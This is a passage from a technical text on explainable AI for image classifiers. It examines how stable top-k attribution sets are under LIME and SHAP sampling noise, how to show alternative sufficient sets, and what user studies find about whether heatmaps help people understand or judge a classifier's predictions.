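Masking one region at a time gives the same scores on every run if the filler is fixed. LIME scores and sampled Shapley values vary because each run draws new masked images. Suppose the waterbird's true Shapley values are 0.30 each for the head and the wing, 0.25 for the lake and −0.15 for the branch, and each run's estimates add independent normal noise with standard deviation 0.03.

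The head leads the lake by 0.05 on average, and the noise in that difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \times 0.03$, or about 0.042. The lake therefore ranks above the head in

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{0.05}{0.042}\right) \approx 12\%$$

of runs, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The same holds for the wing. Some runs put the lake above both, so the shares for each k are:

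| k | Sets returned, by share of runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | {H} 48%, {W} 48%, {L} 4% |
| 2 | {H, W} 80%, {H, L} 10%, {W, L} 10% |
| 3 | {H, W, L} in practically every run |

At k = 2, only the runs that misrank the lake return a sufficient pair. Repeatability does not guarantee faithfulness, because a method can return an insufficient set every time.

Averaging four runs halves the noise and cuts the share of changed sets at k = 2 from 20% to about 2%. It doesn't help at k = 1, because the head and wing are tied, so which one ranks first is random however many samples we draw. Fixing the software's random seed would hide the tie by returning the same region every time.

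Conti and colleagues give a general bound that doesn't assume normal noise. Let $\mu_i$ be the average score of region $i$ over many runs and $\sigma_i^2$ its variance. If $S$ contains the k regions with the highest averages, then

$$\Pr(\text{top-}k \text{ set differs from } S) \le \sum_{i \in S} \sum_{j \notin S} \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}{(\mu_i - \mu_j)^2}.$$

Each term bounds the chance that one outside region overtakes one selected region, and the sum covers every such pair. Like their result on choosing k by attribution share, the bound assumes that the scores vary independently.

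The bound is loose. For the waterbird at k = 2, the lake's comparisons with the head and the wing contribute 0.72 each, so the sum exceeds 1 and the bound gives no guarantee. At k = 3 the sum is 0.03, which guarantees the same set in at least 97% of runs. To guarantee 95% at k = 2, the bound would require about 29 times as many samples, but 2.7 times as many would be enough if the noise is normal. With 49 regions and k = 5 there are 220 pairs to add up, so the bound is mainly useful when a wide gap follows rank k.

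### How often top-3 sets change

The strictest measure of stability is the share of runs that reproduce a reference set exactly. A run that differs from the reference set by one region counts the same as a run that shares no regions with it, and Conti and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too restrictive. When they ran LIME repeatedly on data about mobile phones, no run produced the set derived from the average scores for 5 of the 50 rows.

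A less strict measure is the Jaccard distance, the fraction of distinct regions across the two sets that appear in only one of them. For two top-3 sets, it is 0 if they match, 0.5 if one region differs, 0.8 if two differ and 1 if they share none.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured these changes on tabular data, where each input is a row of named features instead of a picture. SHAP fills the missing features of a row with values from other rows, here a sample of 100. They drew five such samples for each prediction and compared all ten pairs of runs, keeping the classifier and the input the same. Rates were highest for the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tables:

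| Dataset | Features | Pairs of runs with different top-3 sets | Pairs with a different top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 8 | 24% | not reported |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

In the first two datasets, most changes happened near the cutoff and left the top feature in place, but in the last one even the top feature was unreliable. The scores moved so little that a standard distance between the full score lists showed almost no instability. Small movements can still change a top-3 set when several scores are close together.

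One applicant in the German Credit data shows what this means for a reader. The classifier predicted "bad credit risk" with probability 0.94, and two of the five runs gave top-3 lists with no feature in common:

| Feature | Range of ranks | Runs in which it reached the top 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | 1–4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account | 1–5 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit amount | 1–6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 3–11 | 3 of 5 |
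| Loan duration | 2–5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credits | 2–11 | 1 of 5 |

This applicant is an extreme case. For the median applicant in the same data, three features reached the top 3 in at least four of the five runs. But the example shows that a confident prediction can have an unstable explanation.

A larger k can make the selected set less stable. On German Credit, averaged over four ways of choosing the background rows, the set changed in 14% of pairs at k = 2, 26% at k = 3, 36% at k = 4 and 46% at k = 5. On Give Me Some Credit, raising the number of background rows from 100 to 1,600 reduced changes in the top-3 set from 49% to 19%.

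These percentages don't carry over to photographs. A fixed filler, such as grey, removes the noise from sampling background rows, but not the noise from sampling masks. But a photo usually has dozens of regions, while these tables have at most 16 features. On a medical dataset with 278 features, the top-3 sets differed in 78% to 84% of pairs, though the setup differed in other ways too. For images, the stability of LIME's rankings also depends heavily on the segmentation, as the scanned-document experiment showed.

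### Steadier methods may measure something else

Some methods reduce noise by changing the procedure instead of adding samples. Hwang and colleagues tested a common shortcut that replaces the random background rows with the centres of clusters found by the k-means algorithm. The explanations hardly changed between runs. But on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, 78% to 90% of the top-3 sets, depending on the type of classifier, differed from those computed with the full background. For a decision tree, 89% differed with cluster centres and only 6% with random rows. The cluster centres define a different filler from the full background, so the explanations are repeatable but measure something different.

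SLICE, a version of LIME for images that Bora and colleagues published in 2024, drops superpixels whose coefficients keep switching between positive and negative across repeated fits, which keeps them from entering the top k by chance. It also masks regions with a blur whose strength it adapts to the image.

A region's coefficient can also be close to zero because the region helps in some combinations and hurts in others. SLICE could drop such a region even though the classifier depends on it. The blur may also leave some evidence in the image, as the experiments on fillers showed. A stabilised method therefore needs the same sufficiency and necessity tests as plain LIME.

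### Small changes to the photo

Even a method without sampling noise can select different regions after a tiny change to the input. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou made this problem widely known in 2019 with *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, which showed that almost invisible changes to a photo could rearrange the heatmap without changing the label. One of their attacks lowered the importance scores of the pixels that had originally ranked in the top k. Because they searched for harmful changes, their results describe a worst case, not the effect of ordinary camera noise.

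When this happens, the classifier's behaviour may have changed too, so the explanation method is not necessarily at fault. Suppose slightly brighter water raises the lake's contribution from 0.25 to 0.31. The full waterbird score rises from 0.70 to 0.76 and the label stays the same, but the lake now has the highest Shapley value, so the top two change from {H, W} to the lake plus either part of the bird. Both rankings are correct for their photos, and a method that returned {H, W} both times would be more stable but less faithful.

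One can check the explanation of an ordinary photo by shifting the photo a few pixels or saving it again with different compression, then repeating the explanation. The region outlines should stay fixed during this check, because a superpixel algorithm may divide the altered photo differently.

A related use of the word "stability" concerns what the classifier predicts when more of the input becomes visible. Jin and colleagues define the stability of a selected set $S$ as

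$$\tau_r(S) = \Pr_T\bigl[\,S \cup T \text{ gives the same prediction as } S\,\bigr],$$

where $T$ is a random choice of at most $r$ hidden regions. An older and stricter guarantee requires the prediction to survive every such addition. The probability is easier to establish, because one can estimate it by sampling. To be within $\varepsilon$ of the true value with confidence $1 - \delta$, it takes

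$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

samples. For an error of 0.1 and 90% confidence, that is 150 runs of the classifier, regardless of the number of regions.

In the waterbird example, the head alone has a stability of 3/4 with $r = 1$ and the lower sufficiency threshold of 0.595. Of the four possibilities, adding nothing, the wing or the lake keeps the score above the threshold, and adding the branch lowers it to 0.45. This stability measures how the classifier treats the head when more of the photo is visible. It doesn't show whether another run of the explanation method would select the head again.

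### Retrained classifiers

Retraining a classifier on the same data can also change which regions matter. If two features carry nearly the same information, the classifier may rely mainly on one of them after one training run and on the other after the next. Hwang and colleagues found that retraining generally changed the explanations more than SHAP's own noise did on the two smaller datasets, and less on the two larger ones.

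Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this observation into a theorem. They consider rankings of features by their overall importance to a model and define three properties:

- *Faithful*: if a model gives one feature a higher importance score than another, the ranking puts it higher.
- *Stable*: the same ranking applies to every model that training might produce.
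- *Complete*: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

They assume that for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model that scores the first feature higher and another that scores the second higher. Under that assumption, no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful at once. A complete ranking must put one of the two features above the other. If it is also stable, it keeps that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them.

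The proof is short and a computer has checked it, but the result is guaranteed only when its assumption holds. Caraker and colleagues argue that it holds whenever the data and the training procedure treat the correlated features symmetrically, which makes either order equally likely. They acknowledge that one step of this argument is informal, the claim that two features almost never receive exactly equal scores. The assumption can fail if training always produces the same model or is inherently biased toward certain features. Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

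The theorem is narrower than its title suggests. "Stable" refers to agreement between different models, so the theorem doesn't rule out a faithful and complete ranking of one finished classifier's features. It also concerns importance averaged over many inputs. The extension to single predictions is about average instability and assumes that variation between models is roughly independent of variation between inputs. The theorem is also harder to apply to photographs, which have no exact counterpart to a table's correlated columns, because a region such as "top left" may hold a wing in one photo and sky in the next.

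Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the importance scores of many retrained models and reporting ties between interchangeable features. This makes sense for learning what a type of model tends to use on a dataset, but it can mislead someone who has to explain one particular classifier's decision. If that classifier relies on the head and half of the retrained ones rely on the wing, the average would show the wing as important to a decision in which it played no part.

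### Several sufficient sets in one photo

Two explanations of the same classifier and photo can also differ because both are true. The waterbird has two minimal sufficient sets, {H, L} and {W, L}, and a greedy search that breaks ties at random returns each half the time. Neither result is an error, although their Jaccard distance of 0.67 looks like serious instability.

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, studied how common this is. They divided ImageNet photos into 49 patches and counted a set of patches as sufficient if it kept at least 90% of the classifier's confidence in the full image. They looked for minimal sets with a beam search, which works as follows:

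1. Rank the patches with an existing heatmap and start one set from each of the *w* highest.
2. Extend each set with each of the 15 highest-ranked patches that it doesn't yet contain, and run the classifier on all the results.
3. Keep the *w* sets with the highest confidence.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the sets reach the 90% threshold.

About 80% of the images had a sufficient set of at most 10 patches, or roughly 20% of the area. When patches were added in the order given by Grad-CAM or I-GOS, a method that optimises a mask, only about half of the images reached the threshold within 10 patches. The classifier was VGGNet, with masked patches set to zero. Blurring them instead made the sufficient sets smaller. Shitole and colleagues attribute this to the sharp edges that zeros create, though the blur may also have left some evidence visible.

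The paper gives conflicting figures for how many images have more than one sufficient set. In one group of results, with *w* = 15, 79% of images have a single sufficient set and 18% have two to four when the sets can't share any patches. If two sets may share one patch, 59% have one and 31% have two to five. But the paper also reports averages of 1.87 and 4.51 sets per image, and says that the most common numbers are two and three, which can't be right if most images have only one. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a later review by the same research group, reports that about 30% of images have more than one set when an overlap of one patch is allowed. These figures support the claim that many images have more than one sufficient set, but not that most do.

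Kelly and colleagues' objection to the 90% rule, described in the section on choosing k, applies to all these counts, since a set can pass while another class scores higher. This can happen only when the classifier's confidence on the full image is 0.56 or lower, because 90% of anything higher is more than 0.5, and no other class can then have a higher probability.

### Structured attention graphs

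Showing every sufficient set would overwhelm a reader, since many differ by only one patch. Shitole and colleagues therefore select three sets that overlap as little as possible and arrange them in a *structured attention graph*. Each set appears at the top as a masked photo, with the classifier's confidence beside it. Below it are versions with one more patch removed, then two, and so on. A branch stops once the confidence falls below 40%.

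The waterbird's graph would have two sets at the top, {H, L} and {W, L}, each with a score of 0.85. Removing the lake from either set lowers the score to 0.60, and removing the bird part lowers it to 0.25. A reader can see that both sets need the lake and that the head and wing can replace each other.

Such a graph can also help explain errors. VGGNet classified a photo of a seashore as "shopping cart" because of a fence that looked like one. The fence alone gave 52% confidence, and the fence with its reflection in the water gave more than 83%. The reflection alone wasn't enough. A heatmap could highlight both without showing that the reflection only adds to evidence from the fence.

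Shitole and colleagues tested the graphs on 60 engineering students, 20 for each type of explanation. Each participant answered ten questions. A question showed two partly hidden versions of a photo and asked which one the classifier would more confidently assign to the original class. Participants answered once without an explanation and then again with one:

| Explanation | Average correct answers out of 10 |
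|---|---|
| Structured attention graph | 8.6 |
| I-GOS heatmap | 5.4 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 5.3 |

Guessing would give 5, so the heatmaps were almost useless for this task. People who used the graphs were also more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, while those with heatmaps were about equally confident in both.

The task suited the graphs because they show the classifier's confidence for several partly hidden versions of the same photo, which is very close to what the questions asked. According to the later review, the study also used images with several explanations, where a single heatmap is at its weakest. When a participant clicked on an answer, the interface highlighted the parts of the graph that overlapped with it. In a follow-up with 40 more students, scores fell significantly without this highlighting, and also when participants saw only the sufficient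 sets without the rest of the graph. The benefit therefore came from the whole interface, not just from learning that alternatives exist.

Participants with the graphs also spent about 70% longer on each question than those with heatmaps. With an earlier version that lacked the highlighting, participants took 140% longer than with no explanation, and their answers didn't improve. Computing a graph with *w* = 15 took 38 seconds per image on one graphics processor, compared with about 4 seconds for a Grad-CAM heatmap.

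### Joint and alternative evidence

A plain top-k picture doesn't indicate how its regions work together. If it marks the head, wing and lake, the classifier might need all three, or any one of them might be enough. Neither is true for the waterbird. At the 0.63 threshold, the correct statement is

$$\text{lake and (head or wing)}.$$

We can also use the same statement to work out which masks would destroy the prediction. If revealing a region never lowers the score, a masked set pushes the score below the threshold exactly when it contains at least one region from every minimal sufficient set. For {H, L} and {W, L}, the smallest such masked sets are the lake alone, and the head and wing together. The waterbird doesn't strictly meet the condition, because revealing the branch can lower its score, but the result still holds here. Masking the lake leaves a score of 0.45, and masking the head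 and wing leaves 0.10.

For any two regions $i$ and $j$, four runs of the classifier show whether their contributions overlap. With a set $S$ of other regions visible throughout, compute

$$v(S \cup \{i, j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S).$$

A negative result means the regions partly duplicate each other, and a positive one means they add more together than separately. Starting from a blank image, the head and wing give 0.60 − 0.60 − 0.60 + 0 = −0.60. The head and lake give 0.85 − 0.60 − 0.25 + 0 = 0, so their contributions simply add up. Reaching the 0.63 threshold still requires both regions, because neither contributes enough alone. Whether two regions count as joint evidence can therefore depend on the threshold as well as on how the classifier combines them.

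### What to do when the regions change

The first step is to repeat the method and count how often each region and each complete set appears. The two kinds of count carry different information, as the waterbird shows at k = 2:

| Method | H | W | L | Complete sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by noisy Shapley values | 90% | 90% | 20% | {H, W} 80%, {H, L} 10%, {W, L} 10% |
| Greedy selection, ties broken at random | 50% | 50% | 100% | {H, L} 50%, {W, L} 50% |

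Hwang and colleagues suggest reporting a "stable core" of features that appear in at least four of five runs. With greedy selection, the waterbird's core would be the lake alone, which scores 0.25. A core is a useful summary of agreement between runs, but it may not be sufficient for the prediction.

Five runs can also agree by luck. A method that returns the same set 80% of the time will return it in all five runs about a third of the time. Twenty runs reduce that chance to about 1%. For LIME, one can estimate the sampling noise without twenty full runs. One runs the classifier once on the usual 1,000 masked images, then refits the linear model on random resamples of those results.

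The next step is to test each distinct set with the others masked. If only some of the sets pass the threshold, the method is unreliable for this prediction, and the reader should see a set that passes. If they all pass, they are rival answers, and averaging them will not show that one is the right answer.

When an explanation is meant to show a ranking, it helps to move k to a clear gap in the scores. With normal noise, the gap must be at least 2.33 times the standard deviation of a single score to keep the chance of a given swap below 5%. For a standard deviation of 0.03, that is 0.07. The waterbird's gap is only 0.05 after rank 2 but 0.40 after rank 3, so k = 3 is a better choice than k = 2. The rule for moving k should be fixed in advance, like k itself. If there is no clear gap within a readable number of regions, the caption can name the regions that are tied at the cut.

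Rival sufficient sets are best shown as separate small pictures, and two or three are usually enough. If the sets share most of their regions, a single caption can describe them instead: "The lake with either the head or the wing is enough to keep the score above 0.63."

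## Showing the regions and what readers infer

Readers draw different conclusions from the same two selected regions depending on whether they appear as outlines on the full photo, as a cut-out on a grey background or as patches of colour.

### Outlines, cut-outs and colours

Outlining the selected regions leaves the whole photo visible, so readers can see what surrounds them. A cut-out hides everything outside the regions. If it uses the same filler as the sufficiency test, it shows exactly what the classifier received in that test, so it suits a sufficiency claim. A photo with only the selected regions masked suits a necessity claim.

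But a cut-out hides evidence against the class along with the irrelevant background. The waterbird's head and the lake alone score 0.85, while the full photo scores 0.70 because it includes the branch, which lowers the score. A reader who sees only the cut-out will probably overestimate the evidence for "waterbird" and can't tell that anything in the photo counted against it. Outlining the head and the lake on the full photo keeps the branch visible but doesn't distinguish it from a patch of sky that has no effect on the score.

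For photographs, Ribeiro and colleagues showed only the supporting superpixels, because these suggest why the classifier would predict the class. They can help explain why an image might be classified as a waterbird, but explaining why the score is 0.70 requires the opposing regions too. A common solution is to show both, with supporting regions tinted green and opposing ones red.

Showing the sign of each score is essential when the method ranks regions by absolute score. If the scores come from masking one region at a time, the top two regions for the waterbird are the lake and the branch. If they are drawn with identical outlines, both look like support for "waterbird".

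The k regions can also be marked equally or shaded by attribution score. Graded colour suits a ranking claim, but not a set found by subset search, where the claim is about the set as a whole. Painting the head slightly darker than the lake would suggest that the lake matters less, even though removing either one from the pair drops the classifier's score below 0.63. Graded colour can also mislead when the software rescales it for each photo, because a top region with an attribution score of 0.05 then looks as decisive as one with 0.60.

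A region's colour must also reflect its score, which is not guaranteed. According to the documentation of VisuaLIME, an alternative implementation of LIME for images, the original software sets the opacity of a coloured segment by the highest value of any colour channel inside it, not by the segment's weight. If the waterbird had a dark head and stood in a bright lake, the lake could get the stronger colour despite its lower score. The claim comes from a competing package, but anyone can check it by rendering two segments with known weights.

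### Where, but not what

A marked region shows where the evidence is, but not which feature of the region the classifier relied on. If the region contains a lake, for example, the classifier might rely on the lake's colour, its ripples or the straight line of its far shore, and the explanation would mark the same region in each case.

*LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) presents a tool that lets the user outline a region, change its colour, shape, position or rotation, and run the classifier again. The paper tests it on a skin-lesion classifier with seven classes and an accuracy of 64.6%. For one photo, the classifier gave 54.79% to "melanocytic nevus", an ordinary mole. Changing the lesion's colour changed the prediction to a benign keratosis-like lesion, at 99.80%. Enlarging the lesion made melanoma the top class, at 52.86%.

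A picture that marks the lesion wouldn't show a doctor how much the classifier's prediction depended on the lesion's colour. But one photo can't establish how the classifier behaves in general, and an edited lesion, like a masked image, may be unlike anything in the training data. Hryniewska and colleagues leave a specialist to judge which changes should affect the diagnosis.

People can look directly at the evidence a classifier uses and still not see it. Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars (2021), in *Towards Human-Understandable Visual Explanations*, studied this with photos of faces. In half of the photos, they darkened rows of pixels by 10% at regular intervals and added a small white square at a random position. A vision transformer learned to separate the altered photos from the others with 100% accuracy. Its attention map mostly covered large areas of face and background, where the stripes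 were, and had no measurable overlap with the square. A reader of that map would see that the face was highlighted but would not learn about the stripes.

Wang and colleagues then smoothed the fine detail out of the photos and retrained the network. Accuracy hardly changed, at 99.8%, and the attention moved to the square. The new map is easier to understand, but it belongs to a different classifier. The researchers recommend the same approach for detectors of computer-generated faces, which also tend to rely on fine detail that people can't perceive. This approach makes sense if the classifier can be retrained, but it doesn't explain one already in use.

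The sepia tone behind the label "retro" is an extreme case, since it has no location to mark at all.

Prabhakaran and colleagues try to add the missing description with MorphoSHAP, a method that extracts connected shapes from the image, computes a Shapley value for each, and labels each one by size and form. The output can be a sentence that describes a large elongated structure and a small circular one as supporting the prediction. However, the method doesn't test whether the labelled properties affect the prediction. Masking an elongated shape removes its colour and texture along with its form, so a high Shapley value doesn't prove that the classifier responded to its elongation. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well when a prediction depends on fine texture.

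Cut-outs also lose the arrangement of the parts. In a pilot study reported in *Minimalistic Explanations* (Schuessler and Weiß, 2019), volunteers marked the regions that made them recognise an object. One person mistook a bottle opener for a key and drew several overlapping circles that covered nearly all of it, because the whole arrangement had looked like a key, a reason that no small set of separate regions can express.

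### Why this class and not another

A top-k picture explains the score of one class, but readers often want to know why that class scored higher than the runner-up. Suppose the waterbird classifier's only other class is "land bird", which gets 0.50 if the head or the wing is visible and another 0.10 if the branch is visible. The full photo then scores 0.70 for "waterbird" and 0.60 for "land bird". The head and the wing have the highest Shapley values for both classes, so the two top-2 pictures are identical.

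The solution is to explain the difference between the two scores. The lake then comes first with a Shapley value of 0.25, the head and wing get 0.05 each, and the branch gets −0.25. Masking the lake changes the prediction, because "waterbird" falls to 0.45 while "land bird" stays at 0.60.

Real heatmaps for competing classes can be just as hard to tell apart. In *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods*, Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues (2021) showed people an animal photo with four unlabelled heatmaps, one for each of the classifier's top four classes, and asked which belonged to the true class. Each survey had 24 questions and about 20 to 25 respondents, who knew machine learning but not explanation methods. They chose correctly 43.9% of the time with Grad-CAM, the best of nine methods, and 22.2% with Integrated Gradients. Guessing would give 25%. A method that subtracts evidence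 for other classes reached only 35.8%, so subtracting that evidence doesn't guarantee that people can tell which heatmap belongs to the true class.

The unmarked area can't settle the matter either, because a region that just missed the cut looks the same as an irrelevant one.

### Finding a bad cue

The best-known evidence that marked regions help people is an experiment in which Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photos of huskies and wolves. Every wolf had snow behind it, and no husky did. On 60 more photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

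They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right. The other two were a husky on snow labelled "wolf" and a wolf without snow labelled "husky". The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it distinguished the animals. They then saw the same photos with LIME's regions and answered again:

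| | Before seeing the regions | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

No control group looked at the photos a second time without the regions, so some of the change may come from the extra time or from students guessing what the researchers wanted to hear. Still, a second look alone is unlikely to have led 13 more students to mention snow. The conditions were unusually favourable because the bad cue filled a whole region, everyone could recognise it as snow, and the students already knew that classifiers learn shortcuts. Nearly half had suspected the snow before seeing the regions.

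Two experiments with text suggest that non-experts can do this too. Ribeiro and colleagues took the newsgroup classifier that relied on words like "Posting" and trained a second version without many of those words. The original was more accurate on held-out newsgroup posts (94.0% against 88.6%), but the cleaned version was more accurate on newly collected web pages about religion (69.0% against 57.3%). Crowd workers saw explanations of up to six posts, with up to six marked words each, and were good at identifying the version that would do better in the real world, even though it had scored lower on the held-out posts.

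In the other experiment, crowd workers marked words for deletion, and the researchers retrained the original classifier without them. In the first round, ten people each reviewed ten posts, with ten words shown per post. Two more rounds with new people produced 250 classifiers. Average accuracy on the web pages improved, and the three rounds took about 11 minutes of human time. This improvement is stronger evidence than a change in stated trust. Ribeiro and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people examined many of a classifier's mistakes on the same newsgroup data without noticing its serious problems, so raw examples alone may not be enough.

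Marked words are easier to interpret than marked image patches because they show both where the evidence is and what it is. When "Posting" is marked, readers don't have to guess which of its properties the classifier used. A marked patch of snow is nearly as clear, but the stripes in the altered faces are not. The cue also has to appear in the picture, and the identification codes on the scanned documents often didn't.

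People may pay little attention to the marked regions even when they are looking for faults. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) cites work by Adebayo and colleagues in which people debugging a model relied heavily on its predicted labels instead of the attribution maps.

### Predicting the classifier

If an explanation conveys how a classifier works, readers should be able to predict its output. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested a simple version of this with crowd workers who had little experience of machine learning, 50 for each study. Participants saw a photo of a bird with four heatmaps for four unnamed species. They chose the species they thought the classifier had predicted and the one they thought was correct:

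| Heatmap | Found the prediction, classifier right | Found the prediction, classifier wrong | Found the correct species, classifier right | Found the correct species, classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 69.2% | 53.6% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 50.4% | 30.0% | 45.6% | 32.0% |

When the classifier was wrong, people using Grad-CAM identified its prediction about half the time, compared with 25% for guessing, but they did no better than chance at identifying the correct species. The maps helped them somewhat to see which species the classifier favored, but hardly helped them judge whether it was right.

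The BagNet results are more discouraging. BagNet is a classifier that adds up evidence from small patches and predicts the class with the highest total, so its heatmaps fully determine the answer. Participants only had to choose the map with the most red, but at least half chose wrong, so even a perfectly faithful explanation can be too hard to read by eye.

Choosing between four maps of one photo is easier than predicting a model's output for a new photo. Kim and colleagues describe a stricter test by Fel, Colin and colleagues, who trained people on examples of a model's predictions with explanations, then asked them to predict its output for new images without explanations. Anyone who succeeds must have learned something general about the model. The structured attention graphs in the previous section did well on a narrower version of this task.

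### Naming the object from its parts

Prabhakaran and colleagues describe part of their user study as a test of forward simulation, but their participants never had to predict the classifier's output. They saw a heatmap beside a photo with everything masked except the top region, and answered "What is this object?" by choosing one of four classes or "Not sure".

The study used 150 ImageNet photos and 43 participants, who completed 976 trials. Each person saw 20 photos, five for each of four methods. The researchers revealed the same area for every method so that none could win by showing more of the photo. They revealed MorphoSHAP's single most important shape, then matched its area with the highest-scoring pixels from each of the other methods.

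| Method | Objects named correctly |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 91.7% |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% |
| ShapBPT | 85.6% |
| PartitionSHAP | 81.6% |

The correct answer was the photo's class, so a participant could score full marks without learning anything about the classifier. The task measures how recognisable the revealed regions are, so a method that always revealed the main object would do very well.

The waterbird example shows that an explanation can be recognisable without being faithful, and vice versa. A cut-out of the head and the wing is easy to name but isn't sufficient for the classifier's prediction. Every sufficient set contains the lake, but nobody would answer "waterbird" when shown only the lake. Carter and colleagues' selected pixels are the extreme case, since the networks could classify them and people mostly couldn't.

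In the study's second part, participants chose which of the four heatmaps was clearest and most accurate, this time seeing the full photo and its label. They preferred MorphoSHAP in 60.1% of trials. They could judge whether a highlight fell on the labeled object but could not check it against the classifier, so this result measures plausibility. Prabhakaran and colleagues also stress that MorphoSHAP had the shortest median response time, at 6.78 seconds, but they found no statistically significant difference in time between the methods.

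To make the naming task test what people learn about the classifier, researchers should ask "What did the classifier predict?", include many photos it got wrong, and offer both the true class and the predicted one as options. Revealing the main object would then no longer be enough for people to answer correctly.

Schuessler and Weiß ran an earlier naming test with paper cut-outs of everyday objects, some made by people and some by LIME. The fifteen participants who returned usable answers identified the object in 75.64% of cases when the cut-out explained a correct label, and in 18.52% when it explained a wrong one. This suggests that an unrecognisable cut-out might be a warning sign that the label is wrong, but the test used only seven objects, so a few difficult photos could have produced the gap.

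The same participants rated their trust in explanations at 3.89 out of 5 for correct labels and 2.17 for wrong ones, but the researchers had already marked which labels were wrong. Participants also preferred the human-made cut-outs to LIME's, rating them 3.83 to 2.99, a difference of 28%. The abstract reports this preference as 79%, which matches the difference between the ratings for correct and wrong labels.

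### Deciding whether to accept the answer

The commonest practical use of a top-k picture is to help someone decide whether to believe a prediction, and here the evidence is weakest. In another part of their work, Kim and colleagues showed participants one prediction at a time with its explanation and asked whether they thought it was correct:

| Photos and explanation | Believed when right | Believed when wrong | Difference (points) |
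|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| Birds, BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 70.8% | 55.2% | 15.6 |
| ImageNet, BagNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.6 |

People believed most of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for a claim one has already been given. But their experiment can't show that the heatmaps increased belief, because no group judged the predictions without them. Such a group would have had nothing to judge, since the researchers had removed the class names to stop people from relying on their own knowledge.

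*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague concepts on fine scales and for hiding some of the values a model uses. These objections mainly concern classifiers that compare an image with stored examples, which Kim and colleagues also tested. They are weaker against the heatmap results, which come from simple yes-or-no questions.

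Nguyen and colleagues did include a group without explanations. They showed 320 non-experts a photo, a classifier's top label and its confidence score, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants saw nothing else, and the others also saw one kind of visual aid. Extremal Perturbation is the closest of these to a top-k explanation, because it searches for a fixed share of the pixels that maximises the class score. The study's version added up four such masks, covering from 2.5% to 20% of the photo. Another group saw a map from a program that highlights the most eye-catching object in any photo and has no connection to the classifier. These are the average shares of correct decisions:

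| Shown besides the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Map of the most eye-catching object | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three similar training photos of the predicted class | 76.08% | 57.20% |

For everyday objects, the heatmaps made little difference. For dog breeds, Extremal Perturbation lowered accuracy by five points, a statistically significant drop. The researchers had chosen a difficult mix of photos, a third of them altered to fool the classifier, so about two thirds of the labels were wrong. Someone who rejected every label would have been right about 67% of the time, which is better than any group did on the dogs.

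The results look better when weighted to match an ordinary collection of unaltered photos. On ImageNet, a program that accepted every label above a fixed confidence was right 80.79% of the time. People who saw only the label and confidence reached 84.79%, and those who also saw heatmaps reached up to 88.77%. But all three kinds of heatmap, including one unrelated to the classifier, beat the program by roughly 6 to 8 points, so at least part of the benefit can't come from information about the classifier. A highlight may direct people's attention to the object or make them more careful. Users of the unrelated map tended to reject more labels.

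On ordinary dog photos, people shown confidence scores did worse than the program, which scored 81.14%, whether or not they also saw a heatmap. Most of them couldn't tell similar breeds apart, and highlighting a body region didn't show them which feature distinguishes one breed from another. On the altered dog photos, people tended to accept wrong labels more often when they saw a heatmap or similar photos alongside the confidence score than when they saw the score alone. This comparison, which HIVE couldn't make, suggests that explanations can increase belief in errors.

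Even among people with machine learning expertise, heatmaps did worse than similar training photos. In a small follow-up with 11 researchers and doctoral students, those using Grad-CAM were right 68.00% of the time and those using the photos 76.67%. The groups had only five and six people, so the exact size of the gap is unreliable.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that heatmaps help so little with this decision because they often highlight the main object whether or not the label is right. A marked bird looks like good evidence for both "bee eater" and "lorikeet". Similar photos from the predicted class let people notice that the colours don't match, but that advantage disappears when readers can't see the difference between the classes, as with some of the dogs.

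Results for other kinds of data are mixed. According to Nguyen and colleagues' review of earlier work, highlighted features improved people's decisions when they judged film reviews, detected fake reviews or predicted low blood oxygen from medical records. The highlights hardly helped with house prices, and heatmaps didn't significantly improve guesses of a person's age from a photo. In one of the text studies, by Bansal and colleagues, the improvement came from people agreeing with the system more often, whether it was right or wrong, which helps only if the system is usually right.

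Samuel and colleagues asked people how far heatmaps justified a classifier's mistakes, and treated higher ratings as better. The nine methods averaged between 3.11 and 3.38 out of 5. A developer looking for the source of an error might value a highly rated heatmap, but the same heatmap could make a mistake look reasonable to someone deciding whether to accept a prediction.

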